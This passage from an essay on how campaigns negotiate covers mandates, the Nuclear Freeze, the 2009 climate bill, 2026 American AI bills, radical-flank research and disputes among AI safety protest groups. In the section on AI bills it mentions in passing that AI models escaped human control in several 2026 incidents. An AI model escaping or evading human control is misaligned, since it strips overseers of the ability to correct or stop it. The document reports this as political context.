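- the minimum terms, without which the campaign will refuse any offer;
- the tradable terms, which the negotiator may give up in return for something else;
- who ratifies a deal, meaning who turns the negotiator's provisional agreement into the campaign's decision;
- the date by which they must answer.

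Suppose the 20 groups and the farmers' union demand a five-year moratorium on planting the grass, independent tests of how far it spreads, and a promise that the seed company will pay to remove stray plants. Their steering committee would settle for three years if the halt covered all farmland. It insists on the tests, because without them nobody will know whether to lift the halt, but it would give up the payments in exchange for other terms. The committee can ratify any offer that meets these minimum terms, and must answer within three days. Anything less goes to all the member organisations, which have two weeks to vote and can accept it only by a two-thirds majority.

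The minister then makes two offers.

| Demand | Minimum | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year moratorium | Three years, all farmland | Four years, all farmland | Permanent ban near rivers, no limits elsewhere |
| Independent tests | Essential | Yes | Yes |
| Company pays for removal | Tradable | No | Yes |

A negotiator without a mandate might well accept offer B, because it meets two demands in full and includes a permanent ban. But the company could then plant most of the country next spring, and no later law could recall the seed. The botanist can reject B immediately, say she will recommend A, and ask whether the company might pay some of the removal costs. The committee ratifies A on Thursday. Groups that want a permanent ban can still object that four years is too short, but they have no grounds for accusing the botanist of exceeding her powers.

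The mandate should also cover what the campaign will give in return. The botanist can promise that the coalition will publicly welcome the moratorium and that its members will stop picketing seed merchants while it lasts. She should not promise that nobody will picket, because she has no authority over people outside the coalition.

Trade unions routinely let members vote on an offer, and rejecting it can lead to a better one. In September 2024 the leaders of Boeing's machinists recommended a contract with a 25% pay rise over four years. Nearly 95% of the members who voted rejected it, and after a seven-week strike they accepted 38%. Most campaigners against a technology cannot strike against the company they oppose, so if they reject an official's offer, the official may withdraw it.

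Deciding who should know the minimum terms is hard. A minister who learns that the campaign would accept three years has little reason to offer four, but members who do not know the minimum cannot tell whether their negotiator kept to it. One compromise is to publish the principles, such as covering all farmland, and tell only the steering committee the minimum number of years.

Campaigns often change their terms more casually than this. In 2025, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement after more than 700 people had signed it. PauseAI announced the change and told signatories they could email to withdraw their names. That was reasonable for a one-word change that PauseAI said did not alter its position. But a campaign that treated silence as consent to a deal with a government would learn of objections only after making the deal.

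### The Nuclear Freeze

Few campaigns have had as much public support to bargain with as the US Nuclear Freeze. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told activists who wanted a unilateral US halt to building nuclear weapons that most Americans would agree to a halt if it also bound the Soviet Union. In April 1980 her institute and three religious peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a colleague also wrote a four-year plan to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the general public, and to enter electoral politics last.

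Activists in western Massachusetts put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the campaign's leaders, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities in the area that Ronald Reagan carried that day. Randy Kehler, who had organised the vote, became the national coordinator after the campaign's first conference in March 1981. The organisers turned down offices from East Coast peace groups and opened a national clearinghouse in St Louis, in the Midwest, to keep the campaign close to ordinary voters. The clearinghouse supported a loose coalition of local groups but could not give them orders.

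The nuclear freeze campaign grew fast. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country until then. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1982 and 1983 put support at around 72%.

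By then the freeze had reached Congress. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution in March 1982, and Representatives Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduced the same text in the House. The campaign wanted an immediate freeze, but the resolution asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. On 5 August the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, preferring an alternative that put reductions before a freeze. The White House had lobbied hard for this alternative.

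Congress seemed ready to go further that December, when the House voted to cut $988 million for building the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called it the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with prompting the vote but noted that Congress had only delayed the money.

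On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after opponents had spent weeks adding amendments. One required the freeze to end if reductions did not follow within a specified time, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. Others let the United States go on modernising and deploying weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, 1983). The resolution was not binding, and both sides claimed victory.

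Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX. In July an amendment to cut the money for buying the missile failed by 220 votes to 207, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983). In April a presidential commission had made the missile easier to support by presenting it in a package with new arms-control proposals. Moderate Democrats could vote for the freeze in May and the missile in July, and tell voters they favoured both strength and arms control.

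The campaign had no good way to stop this. The National Academies noted that nobody had produced an authoritative, detailed version of the freeze. The campaign's national conference met about once a year, while the House changed the text weekly. With a mandate, Kehler could have told sponsors that the campaign would disown any resolution that let either side deploy new missiles during the talks. The campaign might have lost its only victory in Congress, but members would have found it harder to claim its support without giving much in return.

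In December 1983 the conference adopted a tougher demand, that Congress cut off money for testing warheads, and for testing and deploying new missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. A legislator could not support this and also vote for the MX missile, so the campaign lost some of its allies in Congress. The Senate had already voted 58 to 40 in October to set aside a freeze amendment. The Democrats put a version of the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states.

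After that the press lost interest and the campaign shrank. In 1987 it merged with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an older organisation with more experience lobbying in Washington. The merged group later became Peace Action.

### What the Freeze achieved

Maar argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then weakened the proposal. Reagan's staff also tried to take over the movement's language. One aide warned in 1982 that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze". In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, and could then present himself as the person trying to end the nuclear threat.

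The political scientist David Meyer sees this as a common way for American movements to decline. He argued in 1993 that the American system gives protesters easy access to many institutions, which absorb their energy and break up their demands. In *How to Save the World*, he adds that people stop protesting once officials appear to be dealing with the problem. He still thinks campaigners must negotiate, and then claim victory even when the results are much smaller than their original demands. But claiming victory may persuade supporters that they can stop campaigning. The Freeze's leaders faced this problem in May 1983, when they could not celebrate the vote without also celebrating the amendments.

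Wittner thinks the campaign achieved far more than its record in Congress suggests. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. Wittner also argues that Western peace groups influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and met some of their leaders. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of medium-range missiles.

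The 1983 remark is good evidence that Reagan was thinking about public pressure. The campaign is harder to connect to the treaty, which came when the movement was weak and which depended on a new Soviet leader. Some historians credit Reagan's own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. Wittner overstates the change when he writes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons, because the US Navy was still putting new Trident missiles on its submarines.

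Meyer and Maar also believe the campaign influenced policy, so the two readings are compatible. The Freeze changed what a president could say about nuclear war and probably made him more willing to negotiate, but it got very little from the legislators who voted for it.

### The US climate bill

The environmental groups behind the American climate bill of 2009 negotiated with companies first and sought public support later. In 2006 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others held private talks with companies including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP. In January 2007 they launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which wanted Congress to cap greenhouse-gas emissions and issue permits that companies could trade. Its members hoped that senators from both parties could safely support a deal that business and environmentalists had already made.

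In January 2009 the partnership published a blueprint for a law, which recommended giving companies many of the permits free at first. The National Wildlife Federation thought the terms too weak and left. Representatives Edward Markey, who had introduced the freeze in the House 27 years earlier, and Henry Waxman drew heavily on the blueprint for their bill. To win votes, they agreed to give away about 85% of the permits in the early years. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

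The partnership could not secure even its own members' support for the bill. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left in February 2010, and some of the companies had also belonged to trade associations that fought the bill. Signing the blueprint had given the companies a say in the terms without obliging them to spend anything defending it.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that the environmental groups had put too much faith in bargaining among insiders. They expected help from Republicans while conservative activists were threatening to unseat any Republican who compromised. They had experts and lobbyists in Washington but few organised supporters in the states of undecided senators, and they relied on advertising to make up for this. Skocpol compared them with the campaign for health reform, which had built a coalition of unions and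 community groups across the country before Congress began work. She recommended a simpler climate policy that would return money from the permits directly to citizens, giving them a reason to defend the policy.

Her critics thought she blamed the wrong people. Joseph Romm, who wrote about climate policy for a left-leaning think tank, put more of the blame on President Obama, who had not pushed the bill hard, and on Senate rules that let 41 senators block it. Others pointed to the recession. The comparison with health reform is also imperfect. Obama gave that bill priority, and it promised insurance to people who knew they needed it. Even so, it passed the Senate with exactly the 60 votes it needed, all from Democrats and their allies. A climate bill needed votes from some of the same senators, who represented states that mined coal or burned a lot of it, and better organising might not have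 won them over. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that the bill would have had a 55% chance of becoming law without lobbying, and that lobbying by all sides cut this to 42%.

These objections weaken Skocpol's explanation of why the bill failed more than they weaken her advice about what to build. A senator from Ohio who doubted the bill would hear from worried factory owners at home, and the partnership had too few people there to answer them. The Freeze had active groups in most congressional districts but nobody with the authority to bargain over the text. A campaign needs both local groups and negotiators with that authority, and the two need to be in touch before the first offer comes.

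### The American AI bills of 2026

By December 2026 campaigners on AI had several American bills to choose from, none of which had become law.

| Measure | Sponsors | Main provisions | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Bans superintelligence and creates a new federal department | Yes. Advanced AI would pause until the department had rules in place |
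| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding safety standards | Yes, if the regulator chose to |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Government approval before release | It could stop a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal standards | It could block a dangerous model |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three regulatory bills. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

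Some groups have published minimum terms. In September 2026, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate (ARI, 2026). They said the "minimum threshold" for a federal law was that the government set binding safety standards, independent bodies audit advanced models, and Congress leave stronger state laws alone. The signatories included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as Humans in Control and the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. Because the letter set only minimum terms, these last two groups could sign it without dropping their larger goals.

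None of the three regulatory bills would override stronger state laws, but the revised FRONTIER Act fails the signatories' first test because it has no binding federal standards. The White House has partly met the demand for audits by giving developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop that requirement more easily than Congress could repeal a law, so the groups still have reason to want it in a bill.

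The groups that signed the letter do not all support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive told Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Casar said other critics, some of them in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they worried that Chinese developers would carry on. Supporters can reply that the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, although the American pause would not wait for them.

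Campaigners who want a halt may also object to the bill. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, its pause on advanced AI ends once the new regulator is running and has established rules and a review process. PauseAI wants a pause to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, which could take far longer than setting up a regulator. ControlAI and Stop AI want a ban on superintelligence, and the bill's ban has no end date. But the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence describes AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The lower threshold makes the ban harder to evade, but opponents can more easily say that it would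 outlaw products already on sale.

Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that improves AI, his priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the process that many campaigners fear most, and more politicians might support it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for bans on both superintelligence and self-improving AI. The narrower ban would be hard to define because researchers who use AI to write code are already using it to help build AI. The law would have to specify how much of the work a person must do. PauseAI might accept this ban as a first step, but companies could still train more powerful models as long as people directed the research.

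Delay weakens both proposals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will probably become able to improve itself without human help in 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until July 2028. A campaign that shares Clark's forecast might give up some of the bill's other provisions to have the limits on automated research start earlier.

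Refusing a weak offer has sometimes brought a better one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after PauseAI's volunteers and many others had contacted their senators. In June 2026, a draft bill by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would still have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Over the summer, AI models escaped human control in several incidents, and Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. A group that had accepted the June draft would have given up stronger state laws that the revised bill would preserve. But the revised bill may be harder to pass because Obernolte has not formally joined it, and campaigners could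 not have counted on the incidents.

### Who bargains for the AI safety side

Election spending has brought new negotiators into these talks. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety were raising and spending millions. Legislators who owe their seats partly to these funds will probably agree to talk with them. But the funds answer to their donors and have no members who could vote on a deal.

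Some of that money comes from the AI company Anthropic, which backs Public First. In October, Public First gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a long-standing advocate of AI safety laws. The same month, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A legislator who wants to say that "the safety side" supports her bill can therefore choose whom to ask, and will be tempted to ask whoever demands the least.

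Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors can rewrite them before reintroducing them. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate have agreed on minimum terms, but their letter does not specify which terms they would trade, who would ratify a deal or how quickly. If Trahan offered them binding standards starting in 2029, each organisation could respond differently.

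## Handling militants and breaking with allies

When a campaign settles for less than it asked for, some supporters may turn to methods the others dislike. Suppose the groups opposing the engineered grass accept a four-year moratorium, and members of one group respond by wrecking a research greenhouse. The minister may become keener to deal with the botanist, who now looks reasonable by comparison. Or she may decide the whole campaign is dangerous and stop talking to it. The botanist must decide before the evening news whether to condemn the group, expel it or say nothing.

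The greenhouse wreckers are a radical flank, the part of a movement whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest. They help the botanist if people can tell her apart from them and see her as moderate by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect, but they harm her if people assume that everyone in the campaign is alike. Martin Luther King used the contrast deliberately in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, warning that if white Americans rejected nonviolent protest, millions of black Americans would turn to black nationalism.

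### Research on radical flanks

The American sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). When black protest became more radical, outside donors gave more money, and moderate organisations such as the National Urban League gained most. But two groups that embraced Black Power in 1966 lost much of their outside support. Haines could not show what donors would have given without the radicals, and Jenkins and Eckert's work suggests that foundations preferred moderate groups anyway.

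Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to read about radicals or moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Each person read about two campaign groups. The first had either a moderate or a radical agenda, and used either peaceful tactics or radical ones such as damaging property. The second was moderate, and its description was always the same.

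In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 69.3 out of 100 when the other group was peaceful and 73.2 when that group used radical tactics. The gain was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

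A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This matters for AI campaigns that break no laws but demand more than others do. PauseAI US openly asks for a treaty, and expects most of its impact to come from making moderate safety measures more achievable by doing so. This may work, because a bold demand can introduce an idea that politicians had not considered, but the experiments do not support it.

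Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Nobody in the experiment tried to convince participants that the groups were really one organisation, as a campaign's opponents would.

A larger French experiment did not find that extreme protest increased support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 people, who were either shown a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or placed in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger losses for more extreme actions. If the sample was divided evenly,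 each of the five conditions had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. The effect therefore probably depends on the country or on how people hear about the extreme and moderate groups.

Nylund and colleagues got a milder result from 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and defaced property, but the researchers found no evidence that participants turned against the wider movement. Samples of that size can easily miss a small drop in support.

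### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people shortly before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) translates the second increase into 2.02 million more supporters. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

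News coverage of a United Nations climate conference in the same fortnight could have caused some or all of the rise. Ostarek's team had better evidence than the totals, because people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. They did not become more favourable to climate policies, and the slight trend in the other direction could have been chance. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab, which ran the surveys, wrote in Big Issue that the effect arises when extreme groups "shift the political centre". That claim is broader than what the survey measured, which was how people felt about one charity two weeks later.

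The political results were mixed. In 2023 Parliament gave the police new powers against disruptive protest, and in 2024 a court sentenced five planners of the M25 protests to four or five years in prison, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Labour promised in 2023 to issue no new licences for oil and gas exploration in the North Sea, which was Just Stop Oil's main demand, and won the next election. Just Stop Oil declared success in 2025 and stopped its protests. But Labour had other reasons for the policy, and no survey of attitudes to Friends of the Earth can show how much the protests contributed to it.

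Studies of political results offer less support for militant tactics. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared about 100 mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. Campaigns with an armed group fighting alongside them were no more likely to succeed on average, and they tended to attract fewer participants. Omar Wasow (2020) studied American elections and black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic vote share was 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests, but Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Neither study is about a technology, and both concern violence more serious than damage to a greenhouse.

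A moderate group might gain a few points of goodwill from a disruptive ally that people recognise as separate, but the evidence gives it no reason to want a violent ally.

### Moyer's four roles

Some activists draw a more ambitious conclusion, that a movement needs militants and negotiators and should divide the work between them. Bill Moyer, an American organiser who had worked with Martin Luther King's organisation in the 1960s, developed the best-known version. He first presented his model of how movements progress to Clamshell Alliance activists in February 1978, and was surprised to find them dejected less than a year after their great success at Seabrook. In *Doing Democracy* (2001), he and three co-writers described four roles:

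| Role | What people in it do | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Show that the movement stands for values most people share | Trust official assurances too readily |
| Reformer | Turn demands into laws and policies through official channels | Settle for too little |
| Change agent | Educate and organise the public | Pursue a vision and neglect practical steps |
| Rebel | Protest and disobey, to put the problem in public view | Turn to violence, or isolate the movement |

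In the campaign against the grass, the farmers' union would be the citizen, the botanist would be the reformer, the people picketing seed merchants would be the rebels, and the local groups that hold village meetings would be the change agents. An organisation can play several roles, but a lobbyist who also blockades the ministry will probably find it harder to get meetings there. According to Moyer, activists waste effort by despising the roles they do not play themselves.

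Da Rui and Fournes use Moyer's scheme to explain PauseAI's place among AI safety organisations. PauseAI looks to policy specialists to act as reformers and draft rules that companies cannot evade, which is a sensible reason to stay on good terms with them even if they would never join a march.

The evidence for the scheme is weak. Moyer and his co-writers illustrated it with five American movements of their own choosing, including civil rights and the campaign against nuclear power. They assigned the roles after they knew how each movement had turned out, and did not compare movements that had all four roles with movements that lacked one. Almost any large movement contains lobbyists and rebels, including those that fail. A campaign also cannot use the scheme to judge whether a particular rebel is the useful kind.

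Radical and moderate groups can support each other's message without sharing a name, money or plans. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, from the University of Hamburg, suggests that they should emphasise the same grievances, because the radicals attract attention that the moderates can then use.

### The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100

British opponents of nuclear weapons divided the work this way in 1960, though not by agreement. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded two years earlier, held legal marches and hoped to win over the Labour Party. Its chairman was John Collins, an Anglican priest, and its president was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had come to think legal protest was too slow. Russell and Ralph Schoenman, an American student, began recruiting 100 people to take public responsibility for mass civil disobedience.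 With that many names, the authorities could not easily pick out a few ringleaders.

News of the plan reached the press in late September, days before Labour's annual conference. Collins had not agreed to it and was furious. The conference still voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament on 5 October, a triumph for CND, but its two leaders, Collins and Russell, were quarrelling. Russell resigned as president later that month and led the new Committee of 100.

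The Committee grew quickly at first. Several thousand people sat down outside the Ministry of Defence in February 1961, and the police arrested nobody. They arrested 826 people at another sit-down in April. In September a court jailed Russell, who was 89, for a week because he refused to promise good behaviour. About 12,000 people gathered in Trafalgar Square the following Sunday, and the police arrested more than 1,300. The Committee then planned to obstruct several air bases in December, but too few people came, and six organisers later went to prison under the Official Secrets Act. Russell left the Committee within about a year, and it dissolved in 1968.

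Labour reversed its policy in October 1961. The party leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had spent the whole year organising against the policy in the trade unions, whose votes decided the matter, though CND's critics could blame the sit-downs. CND's Easter marches still drew enormous crowds in 1961 and 1962, so the Committee did not frighten away most of CND's supporters. There is also little sign that the Committee made the government more willing to deal with CND.

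The separation let CND truthfully tell Labour politicians that it did not organise illegal protests, and people who wanted to take part in both legal and illegal protests could belong to both organisations. The Clamshell Alliance later reached a similar arrangement when members who wanted to cut fences formed their own group. But the way the separation happened hurt CND. Its president had begun to set up a rival organisation without settling the matter with its chairman, and the public learned of it from newspapers in the most important week of the year.

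### Hunger strikes and blockades against AI companies

AI campaigners have mostly used legal protest, but a few have gone further. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started another outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing more powerful models if the other companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after a little over two. Neither company halted its work. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026. In Pho's view, few AI safety campaigners are willing to take drastic measures, given how urgent they say the danger is.

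A hunger strike is a radical tactic that threatens nobody except the striker, and none of the experiments described here tested one. It shows commitment more convincingly than a petition and attracts reporters. But a campaign that endorses the strike may have to answer for the striker's health without being able to order him to eat, and the company can end the strike only by dealing with him, though the campaign may not have approved his demands. A campaign that keeps its distance can praise his courage and still say that it did not ask him to strike.

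Stop AI has also blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and several members faced criminal charges for it. The charges brought more publicity in November 2025, when an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at a public event and handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to testify. One contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an online discussion, argues that people who blockade AI offices make campaigners look like caricatures. The experiments suggest that the blockaders will become less popular, but give mixed results on whether anyone else will.

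### Stop AI's response to a threat of violence

Goldman reports that later that month Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders and reportedly spoke of abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said it had blocked his access to its money, told the police it was worried about the safety of AI company employees, and expelled him. It then publicly disavowed his actions. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors.

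Stop AI itself breaks the law, but it had a clear rule against violence. *You can't trust violence* notes that the group counts damage to property as violence. Someone who spoke of giving up nonviolence plainly no longer shared the group's basic commitment, whatever he went on to do. The remaining leaders did not have to judge his reasons, and they warned the people who might be at risk before they knew how serious he was. Losing both founders in the same year was a considerable setback for a small organisation. According to Goldman, Stop AI has since banned any talk of violence on its forum.

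PauseAI has a stricter rule, rejecting all illegal action by its members and refusing to ally itself with people who use violence. It was still linked to an attack on Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man in April 2026, and reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI (2026) responded that a moderator had already warned him about his messages there. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usual after a ban, but stopped when the team realised that investigators might need them.

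PauseAI lists "anyone can contribute" among its values. A group that lets anyone join its server cannot vouch for every member, but it can show that it has a rule and enforces it. The earlier warning helped because PauseAI could point to something it had done before anyone asked. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the attacks on Altman as morally wrong and contrary to the group's strategy. If a campaign says only that violence is bad for its image, people may wonder whether it would still oppose violence if the polls changed.

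### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI's hardest decision about an ally concerned speech. PauseAI has been a registered nonprofit foundation since February 2024. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore directs, is legally separate but, before the break, PauseAI presented it as one of the national organisations in its network. Most people who saw the name on a placard had no reason to think there were two organisations.

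Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The wording left open the possibility of a reconciliation under different leaders, and Fournes told American volunteers in the email that PauseAI still hoped to work with them.

PauseAI's main reason was the way Elmore criticised people. It endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on character, which it said conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. It also thought such attacks were bad strategy, because it believed the AI safety community, which includes many researchers at AI companies, was starting to support a pause, and it wanted to make changing sides easy. It said a movement could not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table", or grow healthily on shaming and personal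 drama.

Elmore has a very different view of the same community. She thinks it is wrong to work for an AI company, to defend one, or to have friends with a stake in what it does. "This is not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea," she wrote. In her account, there is an emergency, and polite criticism is too easy to ignore. An angry confrontation may be what first makes someone reconsider, and public criticism brings in donations and recruits. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she told effective altruists, who have funded and staffed much of AI safety work, that it was no longer worth her time "to try to convince you". She expected their movement to split into supporters and opponents of the industry.

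The two organisations therefore disagreed about who could be persuaded. Insulting safety researchers harms a campaign if many of them would otherwise soon support a pause. If they never will, and their presence makes the companies look responsible, a campaign loses little by shaming them and may gain recruits elsewhere. Nobody has measured which view is closer to the truth.

### Criticisms of both sides

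Many of PauseAI's sympathisers disliked its reasoning. Some thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. They argued that people judge character from actions, and that a campaign asking governments not to rely on a company's promises must be able to say that the company's chief executive breaks them. Others noted that the email contained almost none of Elmore's words, so readers could not judge them. Several suspected that PauseAI was trying to please donors. One commenter, who does not want AI paused but shared PauseAI's low opinion of the American leadership, wished PauseAI had simply called those leaders unconvincing.

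PauseAI's distinction between actions and character is also hard to apply. Protesters have chanted that Hassabis is "reckless", which describes both his actions and his character. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* defended the chant as mild by the standards of protest. PauseAI could have chosen a rule that is easier to check, such as one against spokespeople insulting named individuals who hold no senior position.

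Elmore's critics said that she aimed her harshest remarks at people who shared most of her goals. One AI safety worker complained that she had compared them to a defender of slavery. A British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI approved of her approach. People also argued at length about a blog post in which Elmore imagined AI developers on trial after a disaster and compared their likely defence with one used at Nuremberg. Her critics read it as a call to punish people under laws that did not exist when they acted, and thought it would discourage researchers from changing sides. Others replied that asking for a trial is the opposite of calling for violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might apply.

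Some defended Elmore as a radical flank. They said that when she goes further than anyone else, other people feel free to criticise the companies more openly. One suggested that the movement might need a conciliatory group and a confrontational one, like the good and bad police officers in an interrogation. The research gives this idea little direct support, because the experiments that found a benefit tested property damage, not harsh words. The arrangement could hardly have worked while the two organisations had the same name, since a legislator who heard about an insult from "PauseAI" would have thought less of both Elmore and Fournes rather than comparing them.

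A group's reputation can also mislead people about what the group is doing. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes someone who attended a training conference held under the PauseAI name and found its strategy more reasonable than expected, including its emphasis on nonviolence and a treaty. Others presumably stayed away because of the group's reputation.

After the public notice, PauseAI and PauseAI US still shared a name. PauseAI licenses its name to its chapters and can withdraw it, but PauseAI US is an independent charity that has used the name in its own country for years. Trademark rights generally depend on who has used a name where. One well-known supporter of the break said that, in PauseAI's position, he would probably rename his own organisation to complete the separation. Someone else objected that this would leave the better-known brand with the group that, in PauseAI's view,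 had damaged it.

### How to separate, and what it costs

Breaking with a group is easier if the campaign has prepared for it. The grass campaigners could proceed in this order:

1. **Write the rule.** It should cover violence, damage to property, other illegal acts and abusive speech separately, because allies may accept a ban on one and not another. It should also say whether it applies to members only or to partners as well. A strict rule costs the campaign some committed people from the start. A vague one costs more later, when everybody argues about what it meant.
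2. **Give a warning.** Someone with the authority to do so tells the group privately what it did, what has to change and by when, and keeps a dated copy. This gives the group a chance to stay. It also gives it time to rally supporters or copy the mailing list, and if the group does something worse in the meantime, reporters will ask why the campaign waited.
3. **Publish a notice.** It should name the conduct, quote the evidence and explain whether the break is with a person, a leadership or a whole organisation. Members need to know whether they can belong to both groups and where their donations go. The notice will bring publicity to the quarrel and may lose the campaign supporters on both sides. In a field as short of money as Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes, donors may also use it as a reason to give to neither.
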